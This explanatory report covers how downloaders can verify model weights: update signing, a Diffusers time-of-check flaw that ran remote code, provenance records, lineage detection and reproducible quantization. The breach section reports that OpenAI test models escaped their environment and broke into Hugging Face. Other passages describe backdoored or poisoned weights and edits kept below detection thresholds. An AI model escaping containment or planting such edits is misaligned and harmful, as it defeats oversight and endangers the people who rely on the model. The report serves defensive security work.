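A mirror can still refuse to send anything. The Update Framework's *Security* aims only for a client to recognise when there may be updates it couldn't get. Expiry dates also work only if the client has a correct clock and a recent connection. If someone carries the example model to an offline machine on a USB stick and installs it a month later, the timestamp will have expired even if nothing is wrong with the model.

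The online timestamp key is the one an intruder is most likely to steal. Nesbitt explains that a thief can't use it to add a file, change a digest or approve new keys. However, the thief can prolong a freeze by signing a new timestamp for the same old snapshot every day, until the snapshot expires after a week.

The framework doesn't prevent the reuse of abandoned names if the hub reassigns them. If a stranger registered DentalAI, the hub would sign a new list giving the stranger control of the name, and every check would succeed. To prevent this, the hub would have to retire old names permanently, or the client would have to remember each account's keys and stop when they change without a signature from the old ones.

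#### Do model hubs use it?

No large model hub appears to use The Update Framework for the models it hosts. Sigstore distributes its root keys through the framework, so people who check a model signature through Sigstore already depend on it, but only for the keys. Someone using a mirror can't tell from the badges NVIDIA puts on signed models in NGC whether a signed copy is the latest.

A publisher can act before the hubs do. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* splits TUF into key protection, delegation of roles and prevention of freeze attacks, and notes that people can use some parts without the others. The example publisher could sign a short monthly list with a serial number, an expiry date, and the name, version and manifest digest of each current release. Any mirror could carry the list, which would be a few kilobytes. A downloader with the publisher's key would reject an expired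 list or one with a lower serial number than the last one they accepted. Standard download programs wouldn't read the list, so the downloader would have to check it by hand or with a script.

### One name, two lookups

The files that a model's name refers to can also change during a download. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio, had a flaw of this kind until version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026.

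A model repository can contain program code as well as weights. The Diffusers library is supposed to refuse to run this code unless the user sets the trust_remote_code option. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, the library first fetched the model's configuration file and checked whether it called for custom code. It then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request, including a fresh copy of the configuration. Unless the user had pinned a commit, each request looked up the main branch again. If the owner added malicious code between the two requests, the library would run it because it had checked only the earlier version.

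Zaban and Shani (2026, *FaceHugger*), the security researchers who reported the flaw, measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests, and OSV gives about 0.5 seconds. An attacker would need control of a popular repository and would have to change it repeatedly, hoping that someone's download fell in the gap. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, an average of 0.035 of them are inside a 0.3-second gap at any moment, so 100 malicious changes a day would catch three or four people. That is too few to target a particular person reliably, but enough for an attacker who will take any victim.

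Comparing digests after the download would not have revealed the attack. Every file on the victim's disk would match the hub's record for the malicious commit, because the hub briefly held those files.

#### What pinning a commit would have changed

Pinning to a commit hash instead of a branch name closes this gap because both requests then lead to the same files, as OSV's entry confirms.

Zaban and Shani describe several related flaws that don't depend on timing, and pinning the model's commit would not have stopped these:

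- A repository could contain a code file with a particular name that the check overlooked but the loading program ran. The file could be in the pinned commit from the start.
- A user could take the model from one repository and the code for running it from another. The check looked only at the first repository, and a pin on the model didn't cover the second.
- When the user loaded a model from a local folder, the library skipped the check altogether.

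OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), which covers the second and third of these flaws, rates them 8.8 out of 10 for severity, compared with 7.5 for the timing flaw. The maintainers fixed all of these flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. The Hacker News reports that they recommended that people who couldn't update at once look through a downloaded folder for unexpected Python files before loading it.

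Zaban and Shani found a similar weakness in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. The library records the commit at the start, but some parts of the program don't pass it on, so they look up the branch again when they fetch code. This affects users who have already agreed to run code from the repository. The library prints a warning about the new files, with advice to pin a revision, but runs the code anyway.

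### The breach of Hugging Face

All these checks get harder if an attacker gets into the hub itself. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, before it knew whose AI system was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and carried out the intrusion (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

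Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models and verified that its published software packages were clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which the company traced the intruder's actions from 9 to 13 July. The company concluded that the intruder accessed five datasets and no other customer content, and that no other public models or datasets were affected.

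This is good evidence, but it comes from the company's own logs, which users can't inspect. The table shows what a downloader could have found out alone if the intruder had gone after the example model, assuming the publisher signs the whole release with a key or login that the hub doesn't control.

| What the intruder changes | The hub's own digests | Digests noted in June | The publisher's signature |
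|---|---|---|---|
| A weight file and the digest beside it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Adds a script to the release | Missed | Caught, if the notes list every file | Caught |
| Publishes a false version 1.2 | Missed | Nothing to compare | Caught |
| Points main back to version 1.0 | Missed | Caught, if the notes say that 1.1 was current | Missed |

The hub's digests don't detect the change in any row because the intruder could change them too. The signature misses it only in the last row, because version 1.0 is a genuine release. Detecting that change requires a record of which version was current, such as the publisher's signed monthly list.

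Notes from June are most useful if they include the commit hash. Publishers often update their models, so a new digest on the main branch may be legitimate. The files in an old commit should never change, so any change would be strong evidence of tampering or a serious fault. A new commit dated between 9 and 13 July would not prove tampering by itself, but a downloader could ask the publisher whether it was theirs.

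Such notes would take little space, even for many models. The SHA-256 digests for the 200 models that make up about half of Hugging Face's downloads would fill less than half a megabyte of text, assuming 35 files per model. If several organisations saved that list every week and compared it after a breach, they could confirm the hub's findings for the most popular models without access to its logs. They would have to download the files again and hash them, since an intruder who altered a file might leave the old digest on display.

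Mirrors would also help a downloader check for altered files after a breach. If mirror A last copied the example model in June, its files would show what the hub held before the intrusion. A mirror that copied the model on 12 July would have copied any alteration too, so the downloader needs to know when each mirror last updated.

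## Provenance records: where the weights came from

A provenance record describes how a publisher made a set of weights, which a downloader can't learn just by confirming that they have the right files from the right publisher. It identifies the files by their digests and names the training code, the data, any base model that the publisher started from, the tools, and the people or companies who handled the weights. Publishers usually sign the record so that downloaders can identify who vouches for its contents.

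If the publisher of the example model signs only a list of files, it vouches only that it released those files. CoSAI distinguishes three claims that a signer can make. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives something like a test score. CoSAI ends each claim with the words "as attested by identity A", so downloaders can trust A less if the claim proves false. The OMS signature format can hold all three, but in September 2025 CoSAI still described signed provenance as a plan for future releases of the software.

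### A record for the example model

Suppose the publisher signs this record for version 1.1:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | 35 files, each with its path and SHA-256 digest |
| Base model | None, trained from random starting weights |
| Training code | One commit in the publisher's repository |
| Data | 15 billion documents, represented by the root of a Merkle tree |
| Data licences | All documents licensed |
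| Builder | The publisher's own cluster, run 118 |
| Conversion | Final checkpoint rewritten as two-byte weights, with the checkpoint's digest and the tool's version |
| Handlers | A contractor who cleaned the data, and the publisher's release team |

The subject field ties the record to the weights. Without it, mirror E's operator could attach this genuine record to altered files. If the publisher had started from someone else's model, the base model field would need that model's digest as well as its name, because someone else can take over a name. The training code entry is a commit for the same reason.

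### Build provenance under SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework from OpenSSF, the foundation behind the OMS format. It covers builds, the automated steps that turn source code into a finished program. Nesbitt explains that a SLSA build record names the source repository, the commit and the build workflow, while PyPI's own kind of record shows which registered publisher uploaded a file. SLSA grades build records by how hard they are to forge:

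- At level 1, a record exists, but the person who ran the build could have written anything in it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service runs the build and signs the record.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the steps that its users write.

In training, the build service is the cluster that runs the job. At level 1, an employee who changed the training script could edit the record afterwards to hide the change. At level 3, the employee could still change the script, but the record would show the changed commit. None of the levels protects against the operator of the build service. For ordinary software, that operator is often an outside company such as GitHub, but the example publisher owns its cluster and could make it sign a false record.

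Datasets are also a weak point. SLSA treats them as dependencies, and even level 3, its highest level, requires only a best effort to list all dependencies. A record could therefore omit a whole dataset and still meet that level.

An accurate provenance record can describe a compromised build, as with the first malicious Ultralytics releases. Adoption has been slow, and Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that attributed this to complex implementation and unclear communication.

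### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product, whereas a SLSA record describes the event that produced it. The two main formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both started with ordinary software and later added fields for models and datasets.

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, suggest what a model's bill of materials could record: base checkpoints, merges, major datasets, licences, the models that generated synthetic training data or graded answers, and anyone who can still update the model after release. If a researcher later finds that one dataset contains planted text, a company with bills for all its models can search them for that dataset in minutes.

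*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) criticizes CycloneDX and SPDX for holding descriptions without any cryptographic verification. That is a little harsh, since both formats have room for file digests and a publisher can sign the document. But a bill of materials with no digests or signature is just a text file that E's operator can edit.

### Linking the records together

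Sharif proposes a chain of five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment on a server, and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. Someone who downloads the original weights needs only the first two.

The publisher hashes every training document and signs the root of a Merkle tree built from the hashes. With the example model's 15 billion documents, the proof that one document was in the data takes 34 hashes, or about 1 KB, and the publisher can show it to a court or an auditor without revealing the other documents. Copyright holders and people worried about planted text mostly want proof that a document was absent, which is much harder to provide. The publisher would have to release all the hashes, which take up about 480 GB, more than three times the size of the model. Even then, a search for a document's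 hash would miss a copy with one changed character, because the copy's hash would be different.

Sharif's draft specifies hashing the weight values themselves, either joined together "in canonical order" or layer by layer in a tree. Neither result equals the SHA-256 digest of the file on a hub's page, so the publisher should sign both the weight hash and the file digest. The draft doesn't define the canonical order, so two programs could hash the same weights and get different results. It is one person's proposal and expires on 2 October 2026.

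*Atlas* (2025) describes another framework for keeping verifiable records at every stage of a model's life. It is designed to detect tampering rather than prevent it, and is motivated in part by the question of whether a contractor followed the specified training procedure.

### A false statement with a valid signature

Suppose the contractor slipped backdoor pages into the data before handing it over, and the publisher, unaware of this, signs a record describing all the documents as licensed. Verification succeeds because it tests only whether the publisher made the statement. Trusting the record's contents is safe only if the signer is both honest and well informed, although CoSAI writes that users "can believe the information contained in the attestation" once the signature checks out.

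Sharif's full verification procedure checks the signatures and the hashes that link the records, so it would accept an entry declaring all the data licensed even if some of it wasn't.

How much to trust an entry depends on what evidence supports it besides the signer's word, and that evidence varies by field in the example record.

#### Claims that others can recompute

Anyone with the files can recompute the digests in the subject field. With the final checkpoint and the right tool, they can also repeat the conversion and compare the bytes, as the next section describes, and with all the documents they can rebuild the Merkle tree. An outsider can prove these entries false only if the publisher releases the inputs, and most publishers keep the training data and intermediate checkpoints private.

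#### Claims backed by a build service or hardware

The training code and run number come from the cluster's own records, so they are only as reliable as its operator. Some processors offer stronger evidence by hashing the program they have loaded and signing the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A training run on such hardware could produce a signed statement linking the hash of the training program, the root of the data tree and the digest of the final weights.

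Such a statement would reveal pages that an employee added after the publisher computed the root, because the run would report a different root. It wouldn't reveal the contractor's pages, which were already in the data when the publisher computed the root.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) covers a system that uses the same evidence for another purpose. The company OPAQUE keeps a model's weights encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions set by the model's builder. The machine has to answer a single-use challenge, so an old proof can't be reused. The system's public test suite runs 91 checks, all on made-up certificates and without the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them confirms the software's logic but doesn't test the hardware. Help Net Security also points out that a signature is valid whether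 the key is authorised or an attacker has extracted it from the chip, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Provenance records signed by hardware would have the same limit.

#### Bare assertions

The licence and handler entries rely solely on the publisher's word. An audit can give them only limited support. Sharif cites research finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size. An auditor who examined ten million of the example model's documents at random would have only a 15% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned documents, and might not recognise one as poisoned.

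### Why outsiders can't simply repeat the training

If anyone could repeat the training run and get the same digest, users would need to place very little trust in the record. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024), a report from the European standards body ETSI, treats reproducible training as part of tracing a model. There are several obstacles to reproducing the training of large models.

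Repeating the training run to check where the weights came from would be expensive. Meta reported about 7 million GPU hours for Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as the example model, so a repeat would cost about $14 million at $2 per GPU hour. It would also require the same documents in the same order, and publishers seldom release them.

Even someone with the money and data to repeat a training run would almost certainly get different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Starting from the left, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. Starting from the right, the sum is 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. In a training run, thousands of GPUs add up their results in an order that can depend on timing and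 on how many machines are working. A difference in the last digit of one weight affects every later step. Hardware failures, which interrupted the Llama 3.1 405B run hundreds of times, can also change how the machines divide the work. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but anyone repeating the run then needs the same type of chip and the same software versions.

An auditor could repeat part of the run instead. If the publisher saved 1,000 checkpoints, repeating five of the intervals between them would cost about $70,000. Unless the run was fully deterministic, the auditor would have to tolerate small differences in the weights, which could hide small deliberate changes. And if somebody tampered with the data in only one interval, the auditor would have a one in 200 chance of choosing it.

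### Inferring descent from the weights

Some facts about a model's origin are visible in its weights even when there is no record. When someone trains a model further, most of its weights change only slightly, so the new model still resembles its parent. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, an open-source program released in April 2026, measures this resemblance between two models, or between one model and a database of about 150 known base models.

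The comparison has two stages. In the first, the program reads the models' configuration files, which describe their size and structure, and if these match closely enough it reports a relationship without loading any weights. Otherwise it loads the weights and computes five signals:

- The first uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments inside a model. The program measures how similar selected embeddings are to one another in each model, then checks whether both models show the same pattern.
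- It compares how the lengths of the embeddings are distributed, which reflects how often words appeared in the training data.
- It compares the small normalisation layers, which change little in further training.
- It compares how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
- It compares corresponding layers directly. Cisco says that independently trained models should show almost no correlation here.

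The program combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1. It ignores similarities in the tokenizer, because unrelated models often share one. Pythia and StableLM, for example, have the same tokenizer but no common ancestor.

#### How accurate it is

Cisco tested the program on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. It classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which work out to three related pairs missed and one unrelated pair wrongly matched. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes to a model, such as shrinking it from 12 layers to four. Such changes can explain a missed relative but hardly a false match, since neither model in an unrelated pair was derived from the other.

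The result is also probably optimistic. According to the program's documentation, Cisco used a benchmark of 111 pairs, evidently this one, to decide how much each signal should count. A fair test would use pairs that weren't used for tuning. A false-match rate of one in 56 also matters more in a database search than in a single comparison, because a model with no relatives would produce two or three false matches against 150 base models. The true rate may be lower, since Cisco deliberately chose hard pairs.

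The first stage also conflicts with Cisco's own definition of descent. In its Model Provenance Constitution, Cisco counts two models as related only if a chain of derived weights connects them, through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another), merging, quantization or plain copying. A shared architecture isn't enough. But according to its documentation, the program labels any pair whose structure matches closely enough a "Confirmed Match", which could include models that two teams trained separately from the same published design. The program did correctly separate Llama 2 from Open LLaMA, an independent reproduction, perhaps because their configurations differ in some detail.

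#### A test on NVIDIA's models

Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL avoided this problem by using only the weight signals. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to its documentation. For each of 22 such models, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. On average, about three of the 15 were Qwen models, compared with 1.8 expected by chance. For the six Nemotron models built from Meta's Llama, none of the 15 most similar models were Qwen models.

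VAIL's separate method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, put the groups in the same order. The methods differed on the models NVIDIA trained from its own base weights. These models behaved more like Qwen than chance would predict, even though their weights were no closer to Qwen's than chance would predict. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, though Chang and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes.

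They describe the similarity as evidence consistent with the documents, but not as proof of descent. The averages are informative about groups of models, but having three Qwen neighbours instead of two would be weak evidence about any single model.

#### What it can't show about tampering

Suppose E's operator doubles a random 0.02% of the example model's weights. Measured directly, the similarity between the altered and original weights would be about 0.9999, where 1 means identical. The program would correctly report a match, because the altered model descends from the original, but the digests would differ. The program is also of little use for telling version 1.0 from version 1.1, or a harmless adjustment from a backdoor.

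Cisco notes that an uploader can describe a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch, perhaps to avoid the original's licence. Comparing the copy with the original could expose the false claim without the uploader's cooperation.

### Provenance before testing

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reports that the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that the files match what the publisher released, and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. In the terms used here, this advice concerns integrity and authenticity, since a signed list of files satisfies it without any record of the training.

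Their reason is that tests can't identify a model. The order also matters in practice because a test result applies only to the files that the tester ran. If a company tests one copy and installs another, it needs digests to know that the result applies to the installed copy.

Testing can also miss a backdoor that a signature check would have kept out. Suppose E's operator makes the model misbehave only when it sees a particular sequence of three words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. Some methods are better than blind search, but none is guaranteed to find the backdoor.

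Companies still have to test a model after confirming its origin. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that further training, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks. An accurate record would show that a model had been compressed, but only a test would show how that affected it. For the many models with no signature or record, tests provide most of the evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of such tests and training methods to fix the weaknesses they find. The joint guidance also recommends filters, access limits and human oversight after installation, since checks beforehand can't catch everything.

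### What laws and codes require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to document how they trained them, and to give some of this information to companies that build on the models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Its documentation form asks for evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity where available, such as a secure hash for models distributed as files. It also asks which earlier models the new one came from, but it doesn't ask for a signature or a SLSA record.

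Signatories keep the form for regulators and pass part of it to companies that build on the model. The code only encourages them to consider publishing the information, so someone downloading from a mirror may never see a hash listed on the form. A hash obtained directly from the publisher would be a trusted digest.

Many open-weight models are exempt from this documentation. The exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token (word fragment), training the example model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would be exempt under such a licence. Licences that forbid commercial use or cap the number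 of users don't qualify. Exempt publishers must still publish a summary of their training data, but it describes the sources in words and can't be used to check a file.

Cisco also cites the Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These rules apply to whoever supplies the finished system, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary risk management framework that lists outside AI components among the things companies should manage.

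Signing can't make publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", although CoSAI suggests it does. If the example publisher's customers sued over the backdoor, the signed record describing all the data as licensed would be evidence for them.

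## Quantized and converted copies whose bytes differ from the signed original

Many people run a converted copy of a model instead of the publisher's files. The example model is 140 GB as released, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold, so a typical user downloads a version of about 40 GB that a volunteer has quantized. Its digest doesn't match any that the publisher signed. The digest of a file that mirror E's operator has altered doesn't match either, so users can't distinguish an honest conversion from a tampered one by checking the publisher's digests.

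### Four ways that copies differ

Model files store weights as tensors, which are large tables of numbers. Llama 3.3 70B has 723 of them.

A re-sharded copy has the same tensors divided among a different number of files, like the upload that merges Meta's 30 files into one. Hashing each tensor separately shows whether the weights are the same. *ZipLLM* (2025) explains that the two main formats, safetensors and GGUF, both begin with a header that lists every tensor's name, shape, number type and position, so software can find each one.

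The comparison has to pair tensors by name. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, first hashed tensors in the order they appeared in each file, which made every rebuilt file look different from the published one even though the tensors were identical.

Publishers usually sign digests of whole files, so a downloader with a re-sharded copy may have no trusted hashes for individual tensors. The downloader can instead rebuild the original files. Each safetensors file is a header followed by tensors, so this only requires fetching the 30 original headers, which take up kilobytes, and copying the tensors in after them. The rebuilt files should then match the signed digests. Any mirror can supply the headers, since an altered header would change the file's digest.

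Changing a file's metadata also changes its digest. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, republished its models after removing identifying details. The weights stayed the same, so the release includes lists that map each old digest to the new one. The lists are the publisher's own claim, but anyone who kept an old file can check them by comparing its tensors with those in the new file.

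The second case is a change of container, usually from safetensors to GGUF, the single-file format llama.cpp uses. Per-tensor hashes work for tensors that the converter copies unchanged. However, the converter renames tensors, and for Llama models it also reorders the rows of some, which changes the hashes of those tensors. A verifier can check these cases by exact re-derivation, running the same converter on the signed files and comparing the output with the downloaded copy.

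The third case is a change of number format. Converting bfloat16 weights to 32-bit numbers adds 16 zero bits to each, so a downloader can remove them and hash the original bytes. Converting to fp16, the other common two-byte format, can lose information because fp16 has a smaller range, though it has more digits. It keeps weights near 0.01 exactly but rounds many below about 0.0000076, and nobody can recover the lost digits. A downloader can still check the copy by repeating the conversion on the original weights, since the rounding follows a fixed standard. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, started from Alibaba's own files for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and reproduced a volunteer's fp16 GGUF file bit for bit. A newer version of the converter produced the same tensors with different metadata.

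*llama-gguf-hash* describes a tool that hashes each tensor in a GGUF file and checks the results against a saved list. The tool's default 64-bit hash is fast but doesn't protect against deliberate changes, so a downloader who suspects tampering should select SHA-256.

Quantization is the hardest case because it rewrites nearly every tensor, so per-tensor hashes can't link the copy to the signed original. Rebuilding the quantized file from the original to check for an exact match works only if the person doing it knows every choice that affected the rounding. Otherwise, neither method can show whether the copy came from the original.

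### How GGUF quantization rounds the weights

The popular Q4_K_M format stores most weights as 4-bit codes. It groups them into superblocks of 256 weights, divides each superblock into smaller blocks, and stores a scale and a minimum value for each block. Multiplying a code by its block's scale and adding the minimum gives the approximate weight. The following example leaves out the minimum.

Suppose a block holds the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.52 and 0.69. With a scale of 0.1, the codes are 3, −1, 5 and 7, which stand for 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. The squared errors add up to 0.00100. A scale of 0.101 gives the same codes but lowers the total to 0.00092. The software tries many scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total.

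The person quantizing the model can also supply an importance matrix, or imatrix, a set of statistics gathered by running the model on sample text. It shows which weights matter most, and the software counts errors in those weights more heavily when it chooses scales.

#### Why two computers choose different scales

The search for scales repeatedly calculates a × b + c. A computer can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both operations in one step and round once. If it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, the product is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, so the two-step answer is zero, while the one-step answer is 0.0001. When a compiler merges the two operations into one, it is called floating-point contraction.

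Two candidate scales often have almost the same error, so a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The block then gets a different scale, and some of its codes change too.

Liu and Tsai quantized one file with the same release of llama.cpp on an Apple M4 computer (arm64) and a Linux machine (x86). Each machine produced identical output ten times in a row, but the two machines' outputs matched in only one of four formats, Q8_0, which doesn't search for scales. In Q4_K_M, floating-point contraction changed 0.22% of the weights.

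Turning contraction off with one compiler setting made each of the four formats identical on both machines. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference within measurement noise. A developer had already found the cause and proposed the setting as llama.cpp's default, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

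The problem also occurs outside AI. *Reproducible floating-point results*, a paper for the C++ standards committee, describes banks whose staff approve figures calculated on one platform. If another platform gives different figures, the approval no longer holds.

### What 198 popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai asked how many quantized models an outsider could rebuild bit for bit from published information. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, dropped two that contained no GGUF weight file, and examined one file from each of the remaining 198. For each file, they checked whether published information included the full-precision weights, the imatrix if there was one, the version of the quantizing program, and the compiler, processor type and settings used to build that program.

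None of the 198 met all four requirements. In 148 cases, the weights and calibration data were obtainable, and only the record of the version and build environment was missing. The figure of 148 is an upper bound because, for fine-tuned models, the parent model's weights were counted as sufficient. If the repository has to include the full-precision file, the number falls to 111. Nineteen repository descriptions included the llama.cpp release, but none included the compiler, processor type or contraction setting.

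The result of zero was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment. It also measures how well the builds were documented, and someone who guesses the environment correctly can still rebuild some of these files.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories to find out what information was missing from the descriptions. All were copies of Qwen models by one uploader, bartowski, who publishes the full-precision file, the imatrix and the llama.cpp release. When they used only the information in the descriptions, one of the eight rebuilt files matched.

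The first missing item was the recipe, meaning the format of each tensor. A name such as Q4_K_M refers to a mixture in which some tensors get more bits than others, and bartowski's mixture for the newer Qwen3.5 models differs from the standard one. An outsider can read the recipe from the published file's header, which lists every tensor's format. The second missing item was the contraction setting. On x86, the standard build of the newer release doesn't use contraction, so the recipe was enough.

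The table shows how many tensors matched.

| File | Tensors | x86, description only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 each | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, Q8_0 | 335 each | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
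| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

With both items supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 and five on arm64. Two of the arm64 failures involve one tensor each, in blocks where every weight is zero. The two processor types handle zero divided by zero differently and store different codes. Both sets of codes stand for zero, so the files fail a hash comparison even though their weights are numerically equal.

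The 7B model's Q4_K_M file didn't match on either machine. The uploader made it with an older release that is tuned to the exact processor it's compiled on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the file.

These are favourable cases, since few uploaders disclose as much as bartowski, but other evidence is encouraging. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt both files they tried from a copy of an IBM Granite model once they had the recipe. Patodiya rebuilt five quantized files from the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, and all of their tensors matched, although those files had no record of their build environment either.

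#### Calibration data that nobody could recompute

In the trial, Liu and Tsai used the uploader's own imatrix. They also tried to recompute it from the same model and sample text and the stated release. The new imatrix had the same 186 entries and token counts, but none of the importance values were identical, with a median difference of about 0.0055%.

Quantizing with the recomputed imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, so the uploader has to publish the imatrix itself and its hash, not just a link to the sample text.

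### Why the quantizer's signature is not enough

Suppose a volunteer quantizes the example model and signs the 40 GB result. The volunteer's signature shows who made the file but doesn't show that the file came from the publisher's weights, and the publisher's signature covers only the original files.

Liu and Tsai propose that the volunteer instead sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion:

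- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the recipe, with the format of each tensor
- the exact imatrix, identified by its hash
- the llama.cpp release and build environment
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results to a transparency log. A user who downloads a 40 GB quantized copy could check it against the log instead of fetching the 140 GB original. If honest rebuilds always produce the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy.

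Existing formats don't require all of this. Sharif's draft for life-cycle records, for example, includes a hash of the quantization tool, which identifies the program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on a different computer.

The full-precision weights in the manifest are usually the volunteer's own fp16 file, so rebuilders also have to repeat the conversion from the publisher's signed files. Otherwise the volunteer could insert a backdoor during conversion and then quantize the altered file honestly. A user with enough disk space can avoid this problem by downloading the signed original and quantizing it.

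### Checking only a sample

Rebuilding a few superblocks would take less work than rebuilding the whole file. The volunteer would publish a Merkle root over all N superblocks. The checker would then pick k of them at random, get each with its Merkle proof, and quantize the corresponding original weights to see whether the results match.

If m of the N superblocks are false and a checker samples k at random, the chance of finding at least one false superblock is at least 1 − e^(−km/N) and at most km/N. For a 95% chance of finding one, the checker needs about 3N/m samples, so it needs fewer when the attacker spread the changes across more superblocks.

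The example model has about 273 million superblocks. If an attacker changed 14 million weights (0.02%) chosen at random, about 5% of the superblocks would be false, and 60 samples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker changed only 100 superblocks, the checker would need 8.2 million samples for the same chance, and the Merkle proofs alone would take up about 7.6 GB. If only one superblock were false, the checker would need to check 95% of the file.

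The checker also has to confirm that the original weights for each sample are genuine. If the publisher signed only whole-file digests, this means downloading the original files. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild wherever possible.

### When a rebuild comes out slightly different

If the environment is unknown, a rebuild may not match even an untampered copy, so a checker might ask whether the differences are small enough to come from the environment rather than tampering. Contraction typically moves a weight by about 1.4% of its tensor's standard deviation, while changing a weight's 4-bit code by one step typically moves it by 27%. Counting the weights that moved by more than 10% distinguishes these two kinds of change fairly well.

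An attacker could still hide changes from this test. Honest files from different environments vary, so the threshold has to allow for the pair that differs most. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could make about two million one-step changes, just under 0.2% of the quantized weights, and stay below the threshold. The researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed a tenth of that proportion to plant their backdoor, although their changes were of a different kind.

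A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai edited only the numbers that represent one word, keeping every change below the threshold, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed the edit, which an exact comparison would have caught. The attack worked on only two of three prompts, but it shows that a close match doesn't rule out tampering.

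A similarity score, like the one from Cisco's program, can also link a quantized file to its parent. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a program that scored a 4.4 GB quantized copy of Mistral 7B at 0.998 against its parent, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape, after reading only 149 MB of the copy. Such a score can't rule out small edits here either.

### What an exact rebuild misses

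An exact rebuild confirms only that somebody followed the stated steps. If the full-precision weights contain harmful behaviour, an honest rebuild reproduces it, even when the behaviour stays hidden until quantization, as *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated for GGUF. The manifest records which imatrix the volunteer used, but not why.

A faithfully quantized copy may also fail to work. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks and found seven that barely worked or didn't work at all. The five that Patodiya rebuilt solved none of 164 tasks, and all five were exact quantizations of the released weights, made without an imatrix. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at the lowest precision, adding an imatrix raised the score from zero to between 106 and 113. The smaller 1.5B model worked without one, so the quantization method alone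 doesn't predict failure.

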